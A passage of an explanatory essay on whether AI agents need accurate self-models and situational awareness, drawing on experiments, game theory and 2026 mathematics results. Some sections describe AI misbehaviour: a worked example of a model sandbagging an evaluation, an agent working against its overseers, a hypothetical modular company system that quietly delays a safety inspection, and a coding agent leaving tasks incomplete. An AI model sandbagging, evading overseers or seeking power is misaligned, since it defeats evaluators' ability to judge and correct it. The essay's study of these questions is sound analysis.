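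The pattern reverses on tasks that need no tools. Qwen3-max completed 96% of these tasks with a self-awareness score of only 15.5, which shows that a model can complete nearly all of them while misjudging when it needs help. GPT-5 had the highest self-awareness score, 72.2, and completed 61%. Across all 18 models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.67 between self-awareness and success, but this doesn't show that self-awareness does harm, because the models differ in many other ways.

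This mistake mainly wastes effort. On tasks that needed no tools, models with lower scores made more tool calls. The correlation was −0.75, though it is partly built in because the score penalises unnecessary calls. The user may never notice an extra call that takes a fraction of a second, but the waste matters more if each call costs money or sends a customer's records to another company.

Models often used a tool after correctly judging that it was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned on, did this in 42% of the tasks that needed no tool. Li and colleagues didn't try to improve any model's judgment, so they couldn't measure the effect of better judgment.

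### A gauge for the agent's memory

The clearest causal evidence comes from an experiment on working memory. A language model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at once. An agent on a long job fills this window with emails, search results and its own notes, and must eventually set some of them aside. To choose well, it needs to know how large each item is and how much room is left.

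Models are bad at judging unaided how much of their context they have used. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, asked four models to estimate how much text was in their context, and the typical error ranged from 43% to 84%. The researchers then built a system that shows an agent the size and age of each item in its context and the space remaining. The agent can move items into storage and read them back later.

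Knowing how large each document is can help an agent decide what to remove from its context. Suppose an agent has 20 documents in its context. It still needs 19 of them, which are all the same size, but not the other, which is five times as large. To make room, the agent must remove either the large document or five small ones. If it can see the sizes, it removes the large one. If it removes documents at random until it has enough room, it removes 4.25 useful documents on average and must fetch them again later.

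Xu and colleagues tested agents with and without the dashboard on three sets of tasks, keeping the storage system the same. They also tested a fixed rule that stored items automatically and a basic agent with no storage system. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed.

| Who manages the context | LOCA-Bench (long office-style jobs) | BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | GAIA (shorter, general tasks) |
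|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no storage | 22.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 |
| Fixed rule, with storage | 44.0 | 45.3 | 63.6 |
| Agent without dashboard | 37.3 | 50.0 | 68.5 |
| Agent with dashboard | 50.7 | 58.0 | 73.3 |

On LOCA-Bench, removing the dashboard reduced the number of completed tasks from 38 to 28 out of 75. Without it, the agent stored items 255 times and retrieved them 57 times, compared with 69 stores and 105 retrievals when it had the dashboard.

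The researchers removed only the dashboard, so this is direct evidence that an agent is more capable when it has information about its own resources. The size of the effect is less certain. If we treat the runs as independent, a gap of ten tasks in 75 would arise by chance about one time in ten. But the dashboard also helped on the other two sets of tasks, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall result.

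The agent got this information from ordinary software that counted the text and displayed the result, not from introspection. It also didn't need to know that it was an AI system, who ran it or whether anyone was testing it. So the experiment is strong evidence that an agent benefits from knowing its resources, but no evidence that it benefits from the richer situational awareness that Cotra describes.

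### Can something outside the agent do the same job?

The fixed rule in Xu and colleagues' experiment shows how much an outside scheduler can achieve when the agent knows nothing about its context. The rule provided about three-quarters of the full system's improvement over the basic agent on LOCA-Bench, about a third on BrowseComp-Plus, and a fifth on GAIA. It can measure a document's size and age, but it has no information about which document the agent will need next. An agent that can see the sizes can consider both a document's size and whether it will need that document next.

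In the simulated warehouse, Lin and colleagues found that a simple formula often predicted spending as well as the models did. The formula projected future spending from the average rate so far. If an agent had spent $300 in the first 3 of 12 turns, the estimate for the remaining turns was $900. The models usually predicted the use of warehouse space better than the formula did.

Software can also use information inside a model that the model doesn't use well. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe an experiment in which a classifier read a model's internal activity and improved the model's decisions about when to use tools. They note that the improvement came from the outside intervention, not from the model's own judgment.

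People can also correct for an agent's overconfidence without making the agent any less overconfident. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) considers an agent that can either act on its own answer or pass the decision to a person. If an error costs *R* times as much as the person's time, the agent should act only when its chance of being right is at least

1 − 1/R

If asking a person for help costs $1 and an error costs $5, an agent should act alone only when its chance of being right is at least 80%. An agent that overestimates its chances by 15 points will act when its real chance is as low as 65%, where the average cost is $1.75 instead of $1. An engineer who knows about this bias can tell the agent to act only when its confidence is at least 95%, and the agent will then hand the right decisions to a person.

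This correction works only if the agent is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Gemini's confidence in its finished software hardly differed between correct and faulty solutions, so no threshold could have separated them. Someone would have had to test the code or use other information about which tasks Gemini tends to fail.

In theory, such outside information can replace self-knowledge entirely. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) studies AI systems that are good at some tasks and bad at others that look similar. It proves that a user who knows the system's error on every task can decide when to rely on it just as well as if the system were perfectly calibrated. A company that has used an agent on thousands of similar invoices might come close to knowing this, but one that asks an agent to negotiate an unusual merger will not, and it may discover a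 mistake too late to correct it.

An agent working against its overseers would be unable to ask them to check its plans, and if it attempts a cyberattack it can't complete, the failure may expose it. Barkan and colleagues therefore think that poor self-knowledge limits some of the risks from current models, though they warn that calibration could improve quickly.

Barkan and colleagues give the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions but estimates that it can answer 80, and it aims for a score of 40 to look less capable. It picks 40 of the 80 questions at random to answer properly and gives wrong answers to the rest. Since it can answer only three-quarters of the 80, it scores about 30. The researchers expect that current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice.

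## Can an inaccurate self-model serve an agent well?

In Barkan and colleagues' sandbagging example, the model misses its target because it overrates its own ability. But an inaccurate self-model isn't always harmful. It may simplify without losing what the agent needs, or it may be biased in a useful direction, like a watch that runs five minutes fast and helps its owner catch the train.

### A caricature of attention

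The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain relies on a very simplified model of its own attention. In his account, attention is a competition between signals in the brain, and the winning signals get more processing and more influence over behaviour. The brain has to steer this competition, for instance to keep a person reading while a television is on. *The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) argues that the brain steers it better with a model of attention, just as it moves an arm better with a model of the body.

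The brain's model of the body tracks where the arm is but leaves out muscle attachments and cells. Its model of attention, the "attention schema", likewise leaves out neurons and competing signals. It depicts attention as something like an invisible grasp that the mind uses to take hold of an apple or a thought. Nothing physical fits that description, and Graziano and Webb think this is why people believe they have a non-physical inner awareness.

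That false belief doesn't harm the control of attention, because the brain never has to adjust its neurons one by one. An error about where attention is directed would, and Graziano and Webb compare it to an error about the body. If something nudges a person's hand closer to a cup and her brain doesn't register the change, she will reach too far and may knock the cup over.

In experiments cited to support the theory, people control their attention badly when they don't know what has caught it. In one, a cue on one side of a screen meant that a target would probably appear on the other side. People who saw the cue could turn their attention away from it, but a cue they were not aware of held their attention. This is weak evidence, since people who hadn't seen the cue had no reason to look the other way. Another result is harder to explain without the theory. People identifying letters did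 worse when the motion of nearby dots was too weak to notice than when they were aware of it.

### Does an attention schema help a machine?

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained a small neural network to follow a falling ball and catch it with a paddle. The ball was one black pixel on a 10-by-10 grid. The network could move a three-by-three window, which represented its attention. The picture was clear inside the window, but outside it every pixel other than the ball had an even chance of turning black at each step. At each of ten steps, the network gained half a point if the window contained the ball and lost half a point if it didn't. The network also saw a second grid, the attention schema, which showed where the window was.

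With the schema, the network learned to score about 3.5 of a possible 5 points for tracking, keeping the ball in the window about 85% of the time. A network trained without the schema scored about 0.4, keeping the ball in the window 54% of the time. It could in principle have found the window by looking for the clear patch in the noisy picture, but it didn't learn to in 150,000 games. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or more training might have succeeded.

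The schema in that experiment was simple but correct. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a less accurate one would be enough. Its network had a black square on a second grid and had to learn how to move it. After training, the square did not follow the attention window exactly. A separate network could work out the window's position 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone, 61% from the square alone and 81% from both.

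This rough schema worked as well as an exact copy. The network scored 3.74 of a possible 4 points for tracking, compared with 3.73 for a network whose schema always showed the window's true position. A network trained with no second grid scored −0.39, meaning it lost the ball more often than it kept it. The schema could be inexact because the picture supplied some of the missing information. The schema mattered less when every pixel outside the window was black, because the picture then made the window obvious, and moving the square at random hardly lowered the score.

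The experiment has limits. Piefke and colleagues trained only one network for each noise level and gave it a square that was already the right size. Their network also had no memory of earlier steps, so the square may have helped partly by storing information about them. But Wilterson and Graziano's network had such a memory and still learned badly without a schema.

In a later test, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2024) used the transformer form of attention common in language models. They trained some networks to predict their own attention while sorting images. These networks sorted images no better than ordinary ones, but they did better at tasks that involved other networks. In one task, where guessing would be right half the time, a network had to tell real records of another network's attention from scrambled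 ones.

| Which network had a schema | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 52.8% |
| Only the network that judged | 54.6% |
| Only the network whose attention it judged | 70.6% |
| Both | 80.9% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from being easier for others to read. Pairs of networks also had to colour a picture together without painting the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had schemas earned an average reward of 2.04, while pairs with no schemas earned 1.76. Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network that has to predict itself becomes simpler and so more predictable. However, the networks with schemas also had extra parts that switched off some of their attention, and those parts alone might have made their records easier to recognise.

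The experiments show that a self-model can leave out a lot and be imprecise about the rest. They don't test whether the false part of Graziano's caricature is useful, because none of these networks had anything like a belief in a non-physical awareness.

### Two rivals and a prize

A self-model can also help because it is biased. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) shows how overrating oneself could spread by natural selection.

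1. Two rivals, *i* and *j*, have capabilities θᵢ and θⱼ. The difference between them is zero on average and has a standard deviation of 1.
2. Each rival misjudges the other's capability by an error ν, which is equally likely to be +ε or −ε. It judges its own capability to be θ + k, so *k* is zero for an accurate rival and positive for an overconfident one.
3. Rival *i* claims the prize if it believes it is stronger, that is, if θᵢ + kᵢ > θⱼ + νᵢ.
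4. A rival that claims the prize unopposed gets its full value, *r*. If both claim it, they fight, each pays a cost *c*, and the stronger one gets the prize.

The average payoff is

p(win)·(r − c) − p(lose)·c + p(unopposed)·r

In a sample simulation by Johnson and Fowler, the prize is worth 2, fighting for it subtracts 1, and rivals misjudge an opponent's strength by 1 in either direction. A rival that judges its own strength accurately but overestimates its opponent claims the prize only if it is more than one unit stronger, so it gives up some prizes it would have won. If it also overestimates its own strength by one unit, the two errors cancel out and it claims the prize exactly when it is stronger. When a rival underestimates its opponent, the same overconfidence adds to the error and leads it to fight opponents up to two units stronger. But missing a prize is a bigger loss than fighting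 needlessly, so overconfidence is an advantage on balance.

The table gives the average payoffs under these rules if differences in capability follow a bell curve. The last column shows the payoffs if the prize shrinks to 0.5 and a fight still subtracts 1 from the payoff.

| Rival | Opponents | Prize of 2 | Prize of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Overconfident | Accurate | 0.85 | −0.03 |
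| Overconfident | Overconfident | 0.52 | −0.23 |
| Accurate | Overconfident | 0.33 | −0.16 |
| Always claims | Overconfident | 0.26 | −0.49 |

With the larger prize, an overconfident newcomer does better than the accurate majority, so overconfidence spreads. Once everyone is overconfident, they all earn less than when everyone was accurate, because they fight more. But an accurate newcomer would do even worse.

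Johnson and Fowler prove that a population becomes overconfident whenever the value of the prize is more than 1.5 times the harm from a fight. Underconfidence can take over when this ratio is below one third. Between those two ratios, a mix of overconfident and underconfident rivals is stable, and so is an accurate population if errors about opponents are small enough. If these errors follow a bell curve instead of taking two fixed values, the population becomes overconfident above a ratio of about 0.7, and accuracy is stable only at one exact ratio.

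The advantage comes from the rule in step 3, which ignores the size of the prize. It doesn't come from bluffing, since opponents can't see how confident a rival is. An accurate rival could behave the same way by claiming the prize whenever its opponent seemed less than one unit stronger, and it could then become more careful when the prize shrank. Johnson and Fowler similarly describe overconfidence as a shortcut that produces the same behaviour as a more demanding calculation of risk. So the model shows that a false belief can make up for a crude rule, but not that it is better than a true belief combined with a good rule.

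The overconfident rival also knows a lot about itself, because its estimate of its own strength, though always one unit too high, rises and falls with its real strength. A rival that ignored its strength and claimed every prize would earn only half as much in an overconfident population.

### Do people benefit from flattering beliefs?

In a 1988 review, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most mentally healthy people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are too optimistic about their future. Taylor and Brown held that these "positive illusions" help people be happy, care about others and work productively.

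Critics of the conclusion pointed out that many of the studies had no independent measure of what people were really like, so someone who rated herself above average may have been right. In 1995 Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder compared people's descriptions of themselves with the judgments of observers who knew or had assessed them, and found that people who described themselves too favourably tended to have poorer social skills and to be less well adjusted.

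A 2019 meta-analysis by Michael Dufner and colleagues found that people who overrated themselves tended to be more satisfied with life and less depressed. They also made a better impression on strangers, but this advantage disappeared among people who had known them for a long time, so it seems to depend on others knowing little about them.

These findings mostly concern well-being and popularity, so they are weak evidence about whether overrating oneself makes a person better at a job. A surgeon who believes she never makes mistakes may be happier, but she will also have less reason to check her work.

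### A coding agent that stopped too early

A biased self-model did harm in one commercial AI agent. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes putting Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 into Devin, the company's coding agent. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen keep track of how much of its context window it had used. When it estimated that it was near the limit, it summarised its progress and moved to finish its tasks.

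The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise wrong figures. It took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it still had plenty of room, which would have been sensible if it had been near the limit. Cognition added reminders at both the beginning and end of the prompt to stop it from finishing early.

Another remedy led the model to overestimate its remaining space instead of underestimating it. Cognition turned on a version of the model with a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then acted as though it had plenty of room and stopped taking shortcuts. It didn't need to know the real limit because Devin has its own software for summarising and compressing earlier work. When Cognition relied on the model's own notes instead, performance fell because the notes left out important details.

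The underestimate therefore did harm, though tracking context may have had some benefits. For example, the model ran more commands at once when it had a lot of room and became more cautious as the window filled. Cognition relied on its engineers' observations rather than a controlled comparison, so we can't tell how large either effect was. Xu and colleagues' dashboard experiment is better evidence that correct information about context helps, but they did not test the effect of a false reading.

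### When an error starts to cost

An error about oneself is harmless as long as it leaves the choice unchanged. Let *x* be the true fact, *x̂* what the agent believes, and *a(x)* the action it would choose if it believed *x*. The cost of the error is

cost = u(a(x), x) − u(a(x̂), x)

where *u* is how well an action turns out, given the true fact. If both beliefs lead to the same action, the cost is zero.

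Suppose a coding agent has 80,000 tokens left, and a thorough test of its program would use 30,000. It will run the test whether it believes it has 60,000 tokens left or a million, so neither error matters. If it believes it has 20,000, it will skip the test and may deliver a faulty program. Suppose instead that it has only 25,000 left. If it believes it has a million, it will start a test it can't finish. Believing it has 20,000 will do no harm, because it will skip a test it couldn't have finished anyway.

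An inaccurate self-model can also help an agent that has a poor rule for choosing, because a false belief may lead it to a better action than the truth would. Overconfidence helps in this way when the prize is large. But the benefit lasts only while conditions stay close to those that shaped the bias. When the prize in the table shrinks to 0.5, the overconfidence that had outperformed accuracy begins to do worse. Johnson and Fowler suggest that human overconfidence may likewise have helped in the past but could now do harm in wars, where the losses from fighting are larger relative to the reward.

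This weakens the claim that a capable agent needs an accurate self-model, but it also supports the claim that the agent needs some self-model. The ball-tracking networks learned badly without a schema, and the rival that ignored its own strength fought too often. These agents needed rough information about one or two changing facts, such as where their attention was or how strong they were, but didn't need to know what kind of thing they were.

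That information can be rougher when the work is familiar. In Johnson and Fowler's model, the best-performing bias grows with uncertainty about opponents, so they expect the most extreme overconfidence in unfamiliar situations, where it can also be most dangerous. An agent that does the same kind of work every day can rely on a bias its designers have tuned to that work. The tasks Carlsmith has in mind are too new for much tuning, so an agent doing them would benefit more from beliefs about itself that it can correct.

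## Can tasks be defined so that the agent's situation does not matter?

An agent doing unfamiliar work benefits from beliefs about itself that it can correct. But developers can sometimes define a task so that facts about the agent don't affect the right answer, in which case the agent doesn't need those beliefs. This approach, called task scoping, now works for some very hard problems, including open questions in mathematics. However, someone still has to understand the situation well enough to define the tasks and use the results, and a system that solves scoped tasks may know its situation anyway.

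### Proofs, proteins and programs

A task is scoped with respect to a fact if the best action is the same whatever that fact turns out to be, so the agent gains nothing by learning it. The table applies this test to three tasks.

| Task | Facts the solver needs | Facts that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in the language Lean | The formal statement, the definitions it uses, the rules of proof, the theorems already in the library | Who asked, what the date is, whether the solver is a person or a program |
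| Predicting a protein's structure | The protein's sequence of amino acids, similar sequences in other species, known structures of related proteins | Who will use the structure, whether a laboratory has already measured it |
| Fixing a function so that it passes a test suite | The code, the tests, the version of the programming language, what other code expects from the function | Who owns the code, whether customers are already using it |

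Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts a proof during a safety test, it will also accept that proof when a mathematician runs it, so an agent writing proofs gains nothing by knowing which situation it is in. An agent with limited time would still gain from knowing how much time is left, but the software running the agent can supply that number.

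DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into, which can take a laboratory months to find by experiment. Its inputs do not describe AlphaFold or its developers. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so AlphaFold is good evidence that a system can do very valuable scientific work without situational awareness.

Fixing a function is a less closed task, because a test suite only approximates what people want. Suppose a shop needs a function that rounds prices, and the test suite checks 20 of them. A solver could pass by storing the 20 correct answers, which would be useless to the shop. A solver that aims only to pass would benefit from knowing whether anyone will check another price or read the code. So the solver's situation can matter again when a task's score can differ from its purpose. Lean leaves much less room for this, because it accepts a false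 theorem only if the solver exploits a bug.

### How far closed tasks reach in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems from the research group Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When it came out in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026).

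Models have also answered questions that nobody had answered before. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten long-standing problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. An internal version of Astra produced the arguments, using computation that would have cost roughly $2,000 at the rates for an existing OpenAI model. People helped write up the arguments, and the model translated each one into Lean.

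On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), they covered solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed, or roughly 9%. The average solution took as much computation as three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model.

One of the results concerns multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), says it lowers the exponent for this task from about 2.37 to 2.25. For very large grids, doubling *n* would then multiply the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2, though the method isn't yet practical.

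Some of this work is unreliable. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI revised 14 others. By late November, only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

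The systems behind these results were general models rather than specialised provers. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) describes Astra as a model that OpenAI has since released. General models learn from a lot of text about AI, so these may well have had situational awareness while they worked. The results show that proving theorems doesn't require situational awareness, but they don't show that the solvers lacked it.

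### What the proof checker leaves out

Even in mathematics, some of the work around a proof depends on circumstances. A language model given a famous open problem has to judge what the person wants, since a summary of what is known might be a more sensible reply than an attempted proof. According to thezvi, OpenAI told the model in its prompt to resolve the problem even if it was "open", so the model didn't have to guess. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI did not release its prompts, so the wording is hard to confirm.

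Lean can verify that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but someone also has to check that the statement matches the intended question. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

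Writing proofs for human readers is an even less closed task. OpenAI tried ten research problems in February 2026, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Explaining a proof well also depends on what its readers already know. Infobae reports that one mathematician could not understand the October manuscript about one of his favourite problems, and that another called some of the texts "AI slop". The model could prove a theorem without facts about its readers, but it needed those facts to teach them anything. In any open-ended research, choosing which questions deserve an answer depends on even more such facts.

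### Four proposals

Several proposals for safer AI rely on limited tasks, though they differ in what they withhold from the system.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building tools instead of agents. A tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the user the result, whereas an agent carries the action out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to someone else. The best route depends on where the driver is and when she leaves, so a tool may need many facts about the user's circumstances, but not about its own.

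Eric Drexler extended this idea to a whole economy in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report on what he calls comprehensive AI services. He argues that developers could automate any task people want done, including AI research, with many services that each do a bounded job using limited time and computing power. A translation service, for instance, translates a document and stops. Other services could design new services, so the range of automated work could keep growing without a single agent in charge.

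Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described "STEM AI" in a 2020 survey of proposals for building safe advanced AI. Developers would train a system only on mathematics, science and engineering, and inspect its internal activity to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. It would learn as little as possible about people, so it would have little ability to deceive them. But it would be no use for jobs that depend on understanding people, such as running a company.

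DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, comes close to STEM AI on a small scale. Its language model learned from about 100 million computer-generated examples instead of human text. Together with a program that makes logical deductions, it solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from mathematical olympiads. This is better evidence that a solver can lack situational awareness than the 2026 results, which came from general models and so don't show that training on mathematics alone would have been enough. But the olympiad problems were much easier than the open problems the general models solved.

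*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding goals from an AI instead of knowledge. One part of its "Scientist AI" would generate theories to explain data, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. By design, the system has no built-in situational awareness and no lasting goals. It could estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action will do serious harm, so that software can block the action if the chance is too high. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the design. The paper is a research plan, so it can't show whether such a system would be as capable as an ordinary model.

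A system that only answers questions may still need facts about its situation if its answers change what happens. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing, but its customers would panic if they saw that forecast, which would raise the chance to 40%. To forecast accurately, the system has to know whether customers will see its answer. The user can avoid this problem by asking how likely the bank is to fail if customers don't see the forecast. The right answer is then 5% whether or not they see it, but a regulator couldn't use that answer to predict what would happen if the forecast leaked.

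### Would agents outcompete tools?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools, partly for economic reasons. For example, a trading program that waits for a person to approve each purchase will lose to one that buys immediately. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Gwern says that people want to get to their destination without doing any driving, rather than get good advice about the route.

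He also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about each step should give better answers than one that can't, even if people only want answers from it. The 2026 mathematics fits this argument. According to thezvi, the model's reasoning records show that it spent much of its effort checking its own work, and it had to decide when and how to do that.

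But those decisions concern the proof. To decide when to abandon a failing approach, a solver needs to know how the attempt is going and how much time remains, but not who owns the solver or whether it is in training. Gwern's argument about intelligence therefore supports the need for agentic planning and some knowledge of one's abilities and resources much more than the need for situational awareness.

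His economic argument is harder to answer. A program that trades or drives without supervision acts in the world, and its circumstances often affect which action is best. Drexler disputes that agents have such a large advantage, but Carlsmith points out that many of Drexler's objections concern agents that improve themselves or pursue unlimited goals, and Carlsmith's own argument doesn't rely on agents of that kind.

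### A company made of modules

Even if every task is limited, the systems that do them may be dangerous in combination. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with several systems. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and another generates plans that the first will rate highly. A third predicts whether a panel of people would judge a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into jobs. Together, these systems plan with strategic awareness to raise the company's earnings legally and ethically, though none of them has that goal individually.

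The combined system could also seek power even though none of its parts does. Suppose the company would earn more if it put off a safety inspection of its data centres. The generator produces thousands of plans, and the earnings predictor gives its highest rating to one that delays the inspection. If the plan looks like a harmless change of schedule, the system that predicts the panel's verdict approves it. The earnings predictor needs the information that inspections reduce earnings, but it doesn't need to recognise that it runs in one of those data centres. A company like this could therefore have strategic awareness even if no part of it had self-locating information.

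Supporters of modular designs can reply that people can do some of the jobs, such as approving plans, and can read what passes between the parts. Carlsmith agrees that this may be a useful check, but he thinks companies will probably come under pressure to automate more completely, because people will slow the process more as the AI systems get faster. He also points out that the company plans because somebody designed the system to plan. Its designers therefore know that they should test the whole combination as an agent, not just each part separately.

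### What it costs to cut up the work

Dividing work among specialised systems can improve performance. Carlsmith notes that the best flashlights and cameras outperform those in an iPhone because their makers can optimise them for one function. But people carry the phone because it is more convenient than a bag of separate devices, and a person would likewise rather have one assistant than separate ones for email, scheduling, travel and research. Carlsmith also expects specialised systems to adapt less well when a task changes and to be harder to coordinate.

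Some of that coordination cost comes from lost information. Suppose a project passes through 20 hand-offs, and each has a 2% chance of losing a fact that turns out to matter. If the losses are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

A reviewer who catches half of the losses would reduce this to about 18%, but would need to know enough about the whole project to recognise what is missing. The person or program that divides up the work needs similar knowledge. A system that translates one paragraph of a contract doesn't need to know who the parties are, but whoever gives it the paragraph has to know whether a word in it has a special meaning elsewhere in the contract. So scoping a task often moves the need to know the situation to someone else instead of removing it.

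Formal mathematics is unusually easy to divide into separate tasks, because a mathematician can use a theorem without knowing its proof, as long as the theorem is sound. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. According to thezvi, none of the three had a Lean proof, so no machine had checked the result before the other papers built on it.

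OpenAI also divided very little of this work. It told Scientific American that nearly every October manuscript came from one agent responding to one prompt, though Sutherland would treat this claim as unverified until outsiders can repeat the results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says the Navier–Stokes solution took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars in computing. A swarm has to keep track of which agents are working on what, even if no agent needs to know who owns the swarm.

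### Withholding the facts

If a task doesn't require situational awareness, developers could try to build a system that lacks it. Carlsmith considers this approach important to explore but doesn't want to rely on it. He says coding and some safety research, such as helping to interpret models' internal activity and patching security holes, may not require such awareness.

One method is to remove the relevant text from the training data. Most experiments with this method have tried to withhold dangerous knowledge rather than knowledge about AI. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text that could help someone make biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models were highly resistant to relearning the missing material through up to 300 million tokens of further training, with no observed harm to unrelated abilities.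 Anthropic reported the same year that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction by 33% relative to guessing and preserved its useful abilities.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that removing individual tokens harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents did. Filtering also worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power.

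Knowledge about AI is probably harder to separate from useful abilities. A model that never learned how machine learning works would be a poor assistant for the safety research on Carlsmith's list, and it would struggle with much ordinary programming. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out text about AI, and the resulting model chose harmful actions less often in test questions. But they studied how models behave, not whether a model could still work out what it was.

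A model trained on filtered data can also learn from what it reads while it works. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. An agent with access to a company's files might likewise learn about its own situation from an email about the AI system the company has just installed.

Models can sometimes infer what developers have left out, as Carlsmith warns. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the distances between known cities and an unknown one identified only by a code number. The model inferred that the unknown city was Paris and could answer questions about it. Such inferences were unreliable, especially in smaller models, but Carlsmith expects withholding facts to get harder as models become more sophisticated.

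How well withholding information about a system's situation works also depends on the task. A system that receives only formal statements to prove gets few clues about its situation. A personal assistant has to know the date, who its user is and what she is working on. If it also has access to email and the internet, Carlsmith thinks it would be hard to keep it from learning much of the rest of its situation.

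## What does ignorance of its situation cost an AI in research, strategy and negotiation?

Research, strategy and negotiation depend on facts about the agent's situation, such as its deadline, who may give it orders and the highest price its client will pay. An agent can fail badly without these facts, but a user can put most of them in a written brief. In the best-documented failures, the agents often had the relevant facts but used them badly, or could have looked them up but didn't. Nobody knows how much the ignorance itself harms performance, because researchers have seldom tested the same agent with and without a particular fact.

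The table lists the main facts that change the best action in each kind of work.

| Work | Facts a brief can supply | Facts that change during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The deadline, the budget, the tools, what counts as a finished result | What the agent has already tried, how much time and money it has left |
| Strategy, including running a business | Who may give it orders, what it may spend, what it is able to deliver | What it has promised, what others have learned about it, whether its orders have changed |
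| Negotiation | The client's limit, what the client already owns, how much a delay costs | What it has revealed so far, whether somebody else has made a better offer |

A brief goes out of date, so the agent or some software has to track the facts in the last column. An agent can use everything in the table without knowing which company trained it or whether it is in training.

### Research agents that could see the clock

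Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, rented processors and web access. The agents did almost all the engineering themselves, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

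Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The agents misjudged what makes research publishable, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their experiments, and did not abandon approaches that weren't working. They also managed their resources poorly and drifted from their instructions. Only the last two concern the agent's situation. Their share of the damage is unknown, because the failures overlapped and nobody measured how much damage each one did.

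Missing information did not cause the agents' poor use of resources, since they could check their credits, processors and remaining time whenever they liked and, according to the logs, often did. Yet both finished with more than half their model credits unspent. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never changed course, although it had enough time left to repeat the whole exploration seven times.

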